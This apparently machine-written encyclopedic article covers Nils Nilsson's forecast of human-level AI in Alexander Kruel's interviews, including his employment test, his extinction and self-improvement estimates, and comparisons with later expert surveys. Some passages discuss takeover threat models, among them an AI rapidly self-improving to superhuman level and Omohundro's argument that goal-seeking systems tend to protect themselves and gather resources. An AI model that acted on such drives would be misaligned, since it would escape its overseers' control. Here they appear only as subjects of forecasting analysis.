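# Nils Nilsson's forecast of human-level AI in Alexander Kruel's interview series

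## Nilsson's proposal to measure AI by the jobs it can do, 1984–2010

Nils Nilsson (1933–2019), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100. Human-level AI usually means AI that matches people across the range of things people can do, but Nilsson defined it as machines that can do around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. He gave these estimates in *Q&A with Experts on Risks from AI 2*, an e-mail interview posted on the discussion forum LessWrong. The interviewer, Alexander Kruel, had begun asking researchers about AI and its dangers in 2011 for what became his *Interview Series on Risks from AI*.

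A 10/50/90 forecast lists the three years by which the forecaster thinks an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The percentages are cumulative, so Nilsson's 50% by 2050 includes his 10% by 2030. He therefore gave human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2050, another 40% between 2050 and 2100, and 10% for some later date or never. Spread evenly within each period, that is about half a percentage point a year from 2012 to 2030, two points a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.8 points a year from 2050 to 2100. So he thought the 2030s and 2040s were the most likely decades, but left a 50% chance that it would arrive after 2050 or never.

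Nilsson gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, the first of his three dates, though people often misread this as a prediction that it would arrive then. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, his forecast still stands, but the chance of arrival by 2050 falls from 50% to about 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall before 2050. An arrival before 2030 would be only weak evidence against his forecast, since he gave it a 10% chance. Kruel asked for the probabilities on the assumption that no war or disaster halts progress.

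### From Shakey to the employment test

Nilsson is best known for his work on search, planning, knowledge representation and robotics. In 1968, at the Stanford Research Institute, he published the A* algorithm with Peter Hart and Bertram Raphael. It finds the shortest route through a network by always extending the path with the lowest estimated total length, which is the length so far plus an estimate of the length remaining. He then wrote STRIPS with Richard Fikes. This planner describes each action by the conditions it needs and the facts it changes, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The institute's robot Shakey, a wheeled machine of the late 1960s and early 1970s, used this kind of software to plan its way between rooms and push boxes. Nilsson later became a professor at Stanford. Several generations of students learned from his textbooks, and in 2010 he published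 *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, a long history of the field.

Nilsson was interested in jobs long before he made the forecast. In "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income", a 1984 article in *AI Magazine*, he argued that AI would sharply reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their present job. The problem he saw was that most people live on wages, so when a machine takes over someone's work, that person loses their claim to a share of the output, even while total output rises. An economy that had automated most of its work would need another way to get income to people.

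Twenty-one years later, Nilsson used the same connection between AI and work to propose a way to measure AI. "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", published in the Winter 2005 issue of *AI Magazine*, criticized the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a written conversation with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Nilsson had earlier viewed the test more favorably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1998 textbook defined AI as the field devoted to building something that can pass it.

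Dissatisfaction with the Turing test was common by then. In the same issue of the magazine, *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) listed the usual complaints: the test is too behavioral, too focused on language, too symbolic, and cut off from the physical world. Nilsson argued, in a passage that the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length, that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people can do, including the jobs they hold. He therefore proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do.

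The employment test addresses most of the complaints on Cohen's list. Cleaning a hotel room, for example, has little to do with language, and a program can't do it through conversation alone. But the complaint about being too behavioral applies just as much to the employment test, because a dishwashing machine counts as able to do the job if the dishes come out clean, however it works inside.

### How the test works

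Nilsson took his list of jobs from America's Job Bank, an online service that listed more than 1,500 occupations. An examiner judges whether machines can perform each job acceptably, and the score is the fraction of the listed jobs they can perform. Nilsson meant the score as a measure of progress. It can rise slowly over decades, unlike the result of a Turing test, which is either pass or fail.

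He showed a Stanford class a sample of 22 jobs from the list in April 2008, in the slides of Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, and asked whether anyone could automate them. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner, proofreader and geographer, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, farm worker, small engine repairer, and marriage and family counselor. The mixture matters for the forecast because at least eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual, so software without a body could do at most 14, or about 64%. To reach 80% of this sample, machines would have to do 18 of the jobs, including some of the manual ones.

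Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He asked in return what they thought human-level AI meant: "After all, humans do all of those things." Luke Muehlhauser, an admirer of the test and then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), conceded in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) that the standard was a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. He thought many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a general AI could do the training much sooner because it would learn faster and never sleep.

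In the 2005 paper, Nilsson first wrote that programs must be able to do the jobs, and later considered whether they would also have to be given those jobs. He decided that the capability was enough, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did, and their disappearance wouldn't show what machines can do. Unemployment figures therefore can't determine how many jobs meet his test. A job can count as one machines can do even if millions of people still hold it because of law, cost, habit or customer preference.

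Nilsson also changed his standard between the paper and the interview, requiring fewer jobs but better performance. In 2005 he asked for acceptable performance, gave full marks only for doing all the jobs, and wrote in his abstract that human-level AI would make "most" paid tasks automatable. In his answer to Kruel, he asked for AI that could do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people do. Neither statement of the test specifies whether a job with a million workers counts the same as a job with a hundred.

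### One system or thousands

Someone could in principle pass the employment test by writing 1,500 separate programs, but Nilsson advised against this. In an abstract reprinted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), he proposed instead "general-purpose, educable systems" that people can teach to do any of the thousands of human jobs. He wanted to begin with a system that has minimal though still extensive built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning, and that acquires the rest through education.

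IBM's Deep Blue and Watson are examples of the specialized systems Nilsson wanted to avoid. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Adams and colleagues point out that to use its technology in insurance or call centers, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and have people score the relevant data. They compare this to performing brain surgery on an employee before each new kind of task. Covering a list of 1,500 jobs this way would take 1,500 engineering projects, plus another for each new job added to the economy.

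The idea of an educable machine goes back to Turing, who suggested building a "child programme" and teaching it. In the 2008 lecture, Nilsson listed it last of six approaches that AI had tried, after programming particular skills, programming processes such as search and logical reasoning, imitating the brain, simulating simple organisms, and simulating evolution. He twice asked the students whether some combination of existing pieces would produce human-level AI. He told them they would have to wait and see which approach would succeed, which was much more cautious than the 2005 abstract.

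Nilsson's test counts jobs, so a collection of narrow programs that together cover 80% of the list scores the same as one system that has learned 80% of it. Nilsson recommended generality as a way to reach that score but did not make it a condition of passing. Anyone who treats his forecast as a forecast of general intelligence is also assuming that narrow programs would never get that far. The variety of jobs on the list makes this assumption reasonable, but similar assumptions have a poor record. Muehlhauser recalls that leading researchers of the 1950s thought a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect, which the machines that later beat the best players did not do.

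Near the end of the lecture Nilsson remarked that people were using AI's tools to solve problems in biology, medicine, business and elsewhere, while "little work" was going into human-level AI. He blamed researchers' concern for respectability, which he said had made them conservative. They had drifted away from "strong AI", which tries to mechanise human-level intelligence, and towards "weak AI", which supplies aids to human thought. Nilsson was using "strong AI" to describe ability, whereas the philosopher John Searle, who coined the two terms in 1980, had used it for the claim that a suitable program really is a mind. Nilsson's complaint is much weaker if work on weak AI leads to strong AI anyway, and in 2008 nobody could show whether it would.

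Nilsson's last slide was a chart he credited to Peter Hart, his old colleague on A* and Shakey. It plots age against date, with a 40-year-old diagnostician at about 1970, a 20-year-old hot-rod driver at 2005, and a ten-year-old human at a date marked only with question marks. The chart implies that AI had been acquiring expert judgment first and would acquire the abilities every child has last. If so, AI may well be able to do the financial examiner's job before the roofer's helper's.

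### Uptake, and an economist's objection

The first serious users of the test wanted to revive the goal Nilsson thought his colleagues had dropped. Adams and eleven co-authors had drawn up their roadmap around a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They judged human intelligence too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure of progress, and adopted Nilsson's statement as the "pragmatic, high-level goal" they could agree on. They drew on theories of child development to propose seven scenarios as milestones instead of adopting his scoring, an approach that suits an educable machine better than counting occupations does.

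Muehlhauser went further and made the test his working definition. He placed it last of four tests, in what seemed to him rising order of difficulty. The first three were fooling half the judges in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and earning a university degree as a robot student. To make the employment test usable, he suggested a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's license. Popular summaries have been less careful. A 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* reduced the test to a machine that does one economically important job at least as well as people do. This omits the breadth that was Nilsson's whole point, since a special-purpose program can do a single job.

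The most serious criticism came from the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) and concerns the goal more than the measure. In *The Turing Trap*, he quotes the 2005 paper as an example of a mistaken ambition. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine replaces a worker, from augmentation, in which it lets the worker do something new. He argues that augmented workers remain indispensable, so they can bargain for a share of what they help to produce. Workers whom a machine can replace lose that power, first in the labor market and then in politics, and it passes to whoever controls the machines. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but argues that the recipients could not enforce the arrangement. He cites free trade, where economists promised that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal once they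 had grown powerful.

Nilsson and Brynjolfsson both thought distribution was the hard part. In 1984 Nilsson treated it as a problem that a rich, automated society would have to solve. Brynjolfsson doubts that anyone in such a society would have both the wish and the power to solve it, so he wants to act earlier, for instance by changing the American tax code, which in 2021 taxed top labor incomes at 37% and long-term capital gains at 20%. The Foresight Institute's post is more optimistic. It uses the theory of comparative advantage to argue that people and machines both gain from trade if they differ enough in what they are relatively good at, even when the machines are better at everything. But under that theory, people's share could still be too small to live on. The same post quotes the economist Robin Hanson on machines doing almost all jobs at a cost below human subsistence wages.

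Brynjolfsson's second argument does apply to Nilsson's measure. Suppose, he says, that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to repairing carts. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure and clay pots but none of the medicine or machinery that came later, because most of the value created since then comes from new goods rather than cheaper old ones. By his figures, 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. A job list from 2005 would similarly leave out later occupations. Nilsson's rule about capability accounts for jobs that disappear, but it leaves open whether an examiner in 2030 or 2050 should add new ones, which would make it harder for AI to reach 80% of the list.

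## The interview: Nilsson's dates, reasons and estimates of risk

Alexander Kruel questioned 37 experts by e-mail, according to *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI. He told them that he was not a journalist, that he had no formal tie to a university, and that he wanted to learn how academics saw the risks of advanced AI. The list of interviewees on LessWrong includes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel published Nilsson's answers in one post with those of three other computer scientists: David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Peter Bentley of University College London, and Hector Levesque, who works on knowledge representation.

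Nilsson's forecast most likely dates from early 2012, though the series began in 2011. He recommends an article that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro posted on October 7, 2011, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which came out later that month. In the post before his, Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories gives 2032, 2052 and 2072 as his three years, exactly 20, 40 and 60 years from 2012. A LessWrong reader discussing Kruel's next set of questions also used "now" to mean 2012 to 2014. The end date of the series is less clear. AI Impacts thinks it ended in 2012, while Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, says 2013.

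Kruel kept changing his questions. He asked Nilsson about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", a phrase that several experts found meaningless. By the next post, *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, he was asking about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and one reader thought the answers had improved a lot. Kruel wrote on the discussion page of the *Interview Series on Risks from AI* that he had twice asked LessWrong readers to refine the questions and had changed them both times. Someone still edited the page to call the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out", but that description did not last. The change matters when comparing answers because the later wording leaves out manual work. An AI might do science and programming as well as people long before it could do 80% of their jobs.

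### The three dates

Nilsson warned Kruel that his answers were "maybe hasty", and he objected to the question about dates before answering it. He wrote that human intelligence has many components and that AI was already much better than people at some of them, such as integrating symbolic expressions in calculus. He said it also did better at chess, *Jeopardy!* and many planning and scheduling tasks, and probably outperformed many translators. The claim about translation was generous for its time, since the neural systems that brought machine translation close to professional quality were still some years away. But his general point was sound, because if AI matches people on different components decades apart, the date for "human-level" AI depends on which components are required.

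So he replaced it with his question about 80% of human jobs, and gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as his three years. He did not say how he arrived at these years, which are all round numbers. He cited no trend in computing power and didn't estimate which jobs would be automated first. His remarks about the many components of intelligence explain why he chose the jobs measure, but not why the middle date is 2050 rather than 2040 or 2070.

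The dates do imply something about how he expected progress to go. Take the chance that AI reaches the 80% threshold in a given year if it hasn't reached it already, and assume that this chance stays constant between his dates. For the 18 years from 2012 to 2030, a yearly chance *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)^18 = 0.9, which makes *p* about 0.6%. The same calculation for the later periods gives:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period, if AI has not reached the threshold before | Equivalent chance per year |
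|---|---|---|
| 2012–2030 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 2030–2050 | 44% | 2.9% |
| 2050–2100 | 80% | 3.2% |

The sudden jump in 2030 comes from having only three points, and Nilsson surely had a smoother rise in mind. After 2030 the yearly chance stays near 3% for seventy years, so AI that had still not arrived by 2080 would be about as likely to arrive the next year as it had been in 2040. A flat rate suits a goal that depends on discoveries whose timing nobody can predict, since someone who pictured steady progress towards a visible goal would expect the yearly chance to climb. The flat rate also means that if AI had not arrived by 2030, the date by which arrival is as likely as not would move only from 2050 to about 2053.

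Nilsson's dates depend on Kruel's condition that no wars or disasters interfere and that political and economic development is beneficial. If there were a 20% chance that a catastrophe would permanently stop AI research before 2050, his 50% chance of human-level AI by that year would fall to 40%. His later answers show that he took such catastrophes seriously, but he never said what his dates would be without the condition.

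LessWrong readers mostly liked the 80% threshold, and one thought it the most useful part of his reply. Others noted that the result depends heavily on what counts as a job. One joked that if holding a door open is a job, existing computers might already pass, possibly without being turned on. Counting jobs by the number of people who do them causes a subtler problem, because the count changes as machines take the work. If machines can do the jobs of 80 out of 100 workers, and employers replace 60 of those 80, who find no other work, then 40 workers remain and machines can do the jobs of only 20 of them. The score drops from 80% to 50% although the machines are as capable as before. Scoring machines against a fixed list of occupations avoids this problem.

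None of the other three people in the post gave a year. Levesque wrote that he had no idea. Plaisted had no idea either, but said human-level AI always comes later than people think. Bentley called human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase" and argued that an artificial brain resembling ours would have to go through a very similar evolutionary history. By AI Impacts' count, only 20 of Kruel's 37 experts gave all three dates, so a median of their answers leaves out people like Levesque, Plaisted and Bentley.

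### Extinction, self-improvement and what to do about them

Kruel next asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, defining the term as general AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. Nilsson put the probability at 0.01% during the current century and added, "Beyond that, who knows?"

Kruel next asked how likely a human-level AI, running at human speed with a fast internet connection, was to modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, days or five years. Nilsson said 5% for hours, 50% for days and 90% for five years. He took the question to be about this century and used his employment test as the measure of "superhuman". These estimates are high for someone who thought human-level AI itself might take until 2100. Plaisted considered the same scenario a "far out possibility", since the AI would need robots to build or change its hardware,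 and Bentley said it would not happen. Levesque agreed with Nilsson that the chance was good, reasoning that a machine of human-level intelligence should be able to learn what people know more quickly than they did.

Nilsson thought the risk of terrorists getting nuclear weapons was greater than the risk from AI this century, and he expected global warming and other environmental problems to do more harm than AI. He thought technology would save people from new viruses and probably from meteors, and he didn't know enough about nanotechnology to judge it. The comparison with AI is less informative than it looks, because Kruel had asked about events that could cause extinction, while Nilsson compared environmental problems with AI by their "negative impact". Climate change could do enormous damage without killing everyone. Also, by Nilsson's estimate, any danger with a probability above 1 in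 10,000 would rank above AI.

Plaisted, Bentley and Levesque also ranked AI below other threats, for different reasons. Plaisted expected people to be worried enough to take safeguards. Bentley thought the only danger was AI so stupid that it killed people by accident, and considered a takeover by a pot plant more likely than one by a self-aware machine. Levesque thought other causes of extinction were so much more likely that if humanity survived them all, surviving AI would be comparatively easy. His conclusion doesn't follow, because surviving an epidemic or climate change doesn't teach anyone how to control a machine.

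Nilsson differed from Bentley most over what to do. He wanted work on making AI safe to go on alongside work on AI itself, with "little more" money at first, then much more, then vastly more as general AI came closer. He thought awareness of the risks was too low, and named several people writing about them, including Omohundro, Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and the roboticist Ronald Arkin. He worried that blogs like LessWrong reached only people who were already convinced, and asked how to get the message to Fox News viewers. Bentley thought the whole idea was "blown up out of all proportion".

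Wanting more safety work is consistent with thinking extinction very unlikely. With about seven billion people alive in 2012, a 0.01% chance of extinction means 700,000 expected deaths. The weak point in Nilsson's plan is its timing. He wanted spending to grow as general AI approached, but when Kruel asked for a milestone that would show human-level AI to be within five years, he replied that there was no single one. Levesque did name one, reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old. Without a milestone, funders would have to guess when to move from "much" to "vastly". If Nilsson was right that a human-level machine has an even chance of becoming superhuman within days, a late guess could leave no time to catch up.

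### Do the estimates fit together?

One LessWrong reader found it "rather discongruent" that Nilsson could expect human-level AI this century, expect it to become superhuman soon afterwards, and still put extinction at 0.01%. Nilsson gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and gave such an AI a 90% chance of becoming superhuman within five years. Together these imply a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of superhuman AI this century, or slightly less, since a machine built in the late 2090s might not become superhuman until after 2100. Even if all the extinction risk comes from superhuman AI, the chance that it wipes people out, once it exists, is 0.0001 ÷ 0.81, or about 1 in 8,100.

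That calculation assumes that the AI in the forecast is the same AI that goes on to improve itself, but a machine could do 80% of jobs without being good at redesigning its own software. It also applies the first question's condition about wars and disasters to the second question, and treats 0.01% as the total risk from AI this century. Even under these assumptions, a person could consistently hold all of the numbers by believing that superhuman AI would almost certainly leave humanity alive. The reader is really objecting that this is a very confident belief about machines nobody has built, and that Nilsson gave no reason for it.

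Kruel's wording allows another reading of the 0.01%. Under the question he wrote a formula for the probability of extinction *given* badly done AI. If Nilsson answered the formula, 0.01% is the risk once someone has built a self-modifying AI without a proof that it is safe, and the total risk is lower still. This reading makes his estimate no easier to defend. If 90% of such machines become superhuman, the chance that a superhuman one causes extinction is at most about 1 in 9,000, practically the same as before. Nilsson's phrase "during the current century" also fits the total risk somewhat better.

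A better defense is that Nilsson defined "superhuman" by performance at jobs. His 90% may therefore refer to machines that do human work far better than people do but have neither the goal nor the means of taking over the world. Another reader made this case in the comments, arguing that researchers who set out to automate production would build supply bots that fill orders for paperclips without trying to make as many as possible. On that view, 1 in 10,000 is not unreasonably low.

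How far this helps depends on which jobs the machines can do and whether they will reliably want only what their builders intended. Nilsson's sample list of jobs included computer programmers, and a machine much better than people at programming, engineering and persuading customers would have many of the abilities that worry those who fear a takeover. On the second question, Omohundro had argued in an earlier paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with the goal. Nilsson recommended a later article by Omohundro to Kruel, so he knew something of this line of thought. Under *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Kruel called the argument tautological because it assumes a machine that takes every goal to its logical extreme. People still disagree about this, and someone who sides with Kruel can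 accept both fast self-improvement and a small risk of extinction.

Nilsson may also have assumed that people would do the safety work he recommended. If he expected spending on it to rise "vastly" before general AI arrived, as he advised, then 0.01% could be the risk that remains after a large and successful effort. This is a guess, because Plaisted said he expected people to take safeguards against such a disaster, but Nilsson didn't. The most likely explanation may be that Nilsson, who called his answers hasty, wrote 0.01% to mean "very unlikely" and probably didn't check it against the figures he gave next. His estimate is too rough to support conclusions that depend on the difference between 1 in 10,000 and, say, 1 in 1,000.

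### "On the right track"

Nilsson could name no milestone, but he thought Andrew Ng, Geoff Hinton and, "more popularly", Jeff Hawkins were on the right track in modeling how the neocortex learns, using what he called deep Bayes networks. He probably meant the deep belief networks that Hinton introduced in 2006, which stack many layers, each learning the statistical patterns in the layer beneath it.

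This was a very good judgment of people but only partly right about method. Later in 2012 Hinton and two of his students won the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin with a deep neural network, and today's language models descend from the same line of work. The winning network learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections to reduce its errors on more than a million labeled pictures. It was neither a Bayes network nor a model of the neocortex. Hawkins kept to theories of the cortex, and the leading AI systems draw little on them. By 2015 Nilsson was putting more weight on data. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Dangerous for Economics?* (2015) reports a conversation in which Nilsson, then 82, said the huge databases of the 1990s had made new work on face recognition, speech recognition and translation possible.

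The remark also shows that his dates depended little on any one technique. He believed that Hinton and Ng were heading in the right direction, but he gave AI only a 10% chance of doing 80% of jobs by 2030. That fits his view that general AI would need many different technologies, including learning.

### From extinction to unemployment

In the 2015 conversation, Nilsson called worries about AI and human extinction legitimate but said they were not the only concern for the near future. He wanted international cooperation on autonomous weapons, and he thought "the big problem" was the one he had raised in 1984, how to provide for people who no longer earned a salary. He wrote more about this problem in *The Future of Work*, an essay for the magazine *Pacific Standard* that was part of a Stanford project on the changing workplace. The essay mentions existential threats only as one end of the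 range of opinion about AI, then turns to what he calls his own concern, employment.

Nilsson doubted economists' long-standing reply to such fears, that automation creates more jobs than it destroys. He accepted that it would create jobs but thought machines could do many of the new ones too, so human employment might not grow and might shrink. He wrote that automation had already affected assembly-line workers, postal employees and bank tellers, and would soon affect attorneys, radiologists, stockbrokers and newspaper writers. He expected lasting unemployment, especially among people with little education.

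The argument is strongest under the definition in his essay, where true human-level AI can do *any* task a person can. Machines could then do any new occupation too, and people would keep work only where they are cheaper or where customers prefer them. The argument is weaker at the interview's 80% threshold, because machines still could not do a fifth of occupations. Those occupations could in principle expand to employ many of the people who lose their jobs, much as offices and shops absorbed workers who left the farms. His three dates do not show whether they would expand fast enough, or whether a former bank teller could do the work.

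He listed several ways to share the gains from automation: a negative income tax (the state pays people whose income falls below a set level), more generous entitlements, shorter workweeks, and stock ownership by all citizens, who would collect dividends from the machines that had replaced them. For the near term he suggested putting people to work on roads, bridges and schools, though he expected automation to reach those jobs too. He was much less sure that American politics would allow the larger changes, because opponents would call them socialism, and he thought failing to make them could lead to serious unrest.

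## How the forecast compares with expert surveys, 2012–2026

Two years after the interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom printed Nilsson's three dates in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called them "quite representative of many experts". He gave them as dates for "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that matches or beats a typical person at most human professions. His main text leaves out Nilsson's 80% threshold. This may slightly understate Nilsson's optimism, because "most" could mean 51% of professions, and reaching 80% by the same dates would require faster progress.

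Among the 20 people who gave Kruel all three dates, the median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070, according to AI Impacts. Nilsson's dates were 5, 15 and 30 years later. Part of the gap may come from Kruel's later wording of the question, which left out manual work. The sample was also very small, and it wasn't random. Even with a random sample of 20 AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the field's median would run from the sixth-earliest answer to the fifteenth.

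Bostrom's main evidence was a survey he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They contacted 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. The survey covered four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Nilsson's 50% date of 2050 matches the median for the Greek researchers and for the most-cited authors, and is two years later than the median for the philosophy conference. Only the AGI group's median was much earlier, at 2040. That group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which largely explains why the combined median is also 2040.

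Bostrom's description fits Nilsson's middle date well, but Nilsson's 10% and 90% dates are later than the medians for all four groups. Those medians ranged from 2020 to 2024 for the 10% date and from 2065 to 2093 for the 90% date. Bostrom thought the experts left too little room for a late arrival. He wrote that a 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075, "or even 2100", seemed too low, and Nilsson left 10% for the years after 2100.

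Two earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom describe show how much the answers depend on who is asked. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom put nearly the same question as Kruel's to 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence, and the median 50% date was 2050. In 2006, at a Dartmouth conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% chose "more than 50 years" while another 41% chose "never". Nilsson would have been an optimist in that audience, although the question there set a higher standard than the one he answered.

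The largest survey came a decade later. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defined much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, and others about the full automation of labor. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the results with those of a similar 2022 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

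| Forecast | Respondents | What AI must be able to do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, about 2012 | 1 | Around 80% of human jobs, as well as people or better | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Kruel series, from 2011 | 20 of 37 | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming, roughly as well as humans (wording varied) | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
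| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | 29 of 100 | The same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI, 2023 | 1,714 of the 2,778 | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor, 2023 | 774 of the 2,778 | Every occupation, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2037 | 2116 | – |

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

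The last two rows of the table describe almost the same achievement, but respondents put the 50% date for occupations 69 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. The second difference looks more important, since a small risk of war or disaster could hardly add 69 years by itself. Someone who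 has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give that job's date for all jobs, while the HLMI question's "every task" is abstract enough to answer without picturing a particular task.

Nilsson's 80% threshold is easier to reach than either standard. Machines could meet it at any cost, while failing at a fifth of jobs and doing the rest only as well as people. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give the 80% threshold at least a 50% chance by then, so Nilsson's 2050 is slightly cautious by comparison. By the same logic, the answers about occupations imply only that the threshold has at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2116.

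The date by which machines could do 80% of jobs depends on whether jobs become automatable at a steady rate or mostly early. Respondents expected truck driving and retail sales to become automatable by about the mid-2030s. If the rest followed at a steady rate until 2116, machines would reach 80% around 2100, fifty years after Nilsson's middle date of 2050. But if most jobs became automatable early and a few, perhaps including surgeon, took decades longer, machines could reach 80% before 2050. Respondents weren't asked which pattern they expected, so the survey can't settle whether they were more or less optimistic than Nilsson.

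Müller and Bostrom's definition is the closest of the three to Nilsson's, and it has the same gap. They admit they should have said what "most" meant, and whether they were counting professions or the professions that employ most working people. They chose the name "high-level machine intelligence" because they expected "human-level" to provoke resistance. One expert still wrote back to say they could not tell what a typical human was.

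### Two ways to ask for a date

AI Impacts also asked each question about dates in two forms. Half the respondents received three probabilities and supplied the years, as Nilsson did, while the other half received three years and supplied the probabilities. The two forms should give the same curve, but for HLMI the first put the 50% date at about 2040 and the second at about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Since Kruel asked for years, 2040 is the fairer comparison for Nilsson's 2050, and it makes him look ten years more cautious, even though the goal he was forecasting was easier.

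How researchers combine answers also matters, particularly for the 10% dates. Müller and Bostrom took the median of everyone's 10% years. AI Impacts fitted a curve with a long late tail to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps call for judgment. Suppose ten people are each certain of a different date, spaced ten years apart from 2030 to 2120. The median of their 10% dates is 2075, but the averaged curve reaches 10% in 2030, because by then one person in ten is sure that the AI has arrived. The averaged curve therefore reflects disagreement between people as well as each person's own uncertainty. So the 10% date of 2027 for HLMI doesn't mean that a typical researcher in 2023 gave it a 10% chance within four years, and it is a poor comparison for Nilsson's 2030, which was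 one person's estimate.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" when asked for their 90% date, and the published figures exclude them. Counting those answers as later than any year would move the median 90% date past 2075, to roughly the 60th percentile of the years given. The mean 50% date (2081) was 41 years later than the median because a few respondents chose very distant years from a menu that ran to the year 5000.

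A bigger sample fixes only some of these problems. AI Impacts contacted people at 18,459 working e-mail addresses, offering $50 for taking part, and 15% replied. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. This seems to have biased the results little, at least on risk, since their answers were much the same as everyone else's. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, 65% of the AGI group replied but only 10% of the Greek association did. The AGI group had just attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, and its enthusiasm for the subject is one likely reason the combined dates were early.

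### The shift of 2023 and what followed

The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 2060 in its 2022 survey. In the October 2023 survey, it fell by 13 years to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor fell by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also added four publication venues to the original two, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions, so the change in the sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

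The same respondents changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. The date for all human work moved by 48 years, so respondents were probably very unsure of it. Nilsson's forecast of 2050, which was not updated, went from ten years earlier than the survey result to three years later.

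Newer results are harder to compare with his. In the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent polls, and Grace replied on July 30, 2025 that the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey should be out soon. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still listed the 2047 figure as the latest from a large expert survey. That review defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to Nilsson's idea of human-level AI. It reports that the central estimates of prediction markets and of models that extrapolate from computing power fall in the 2030s. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

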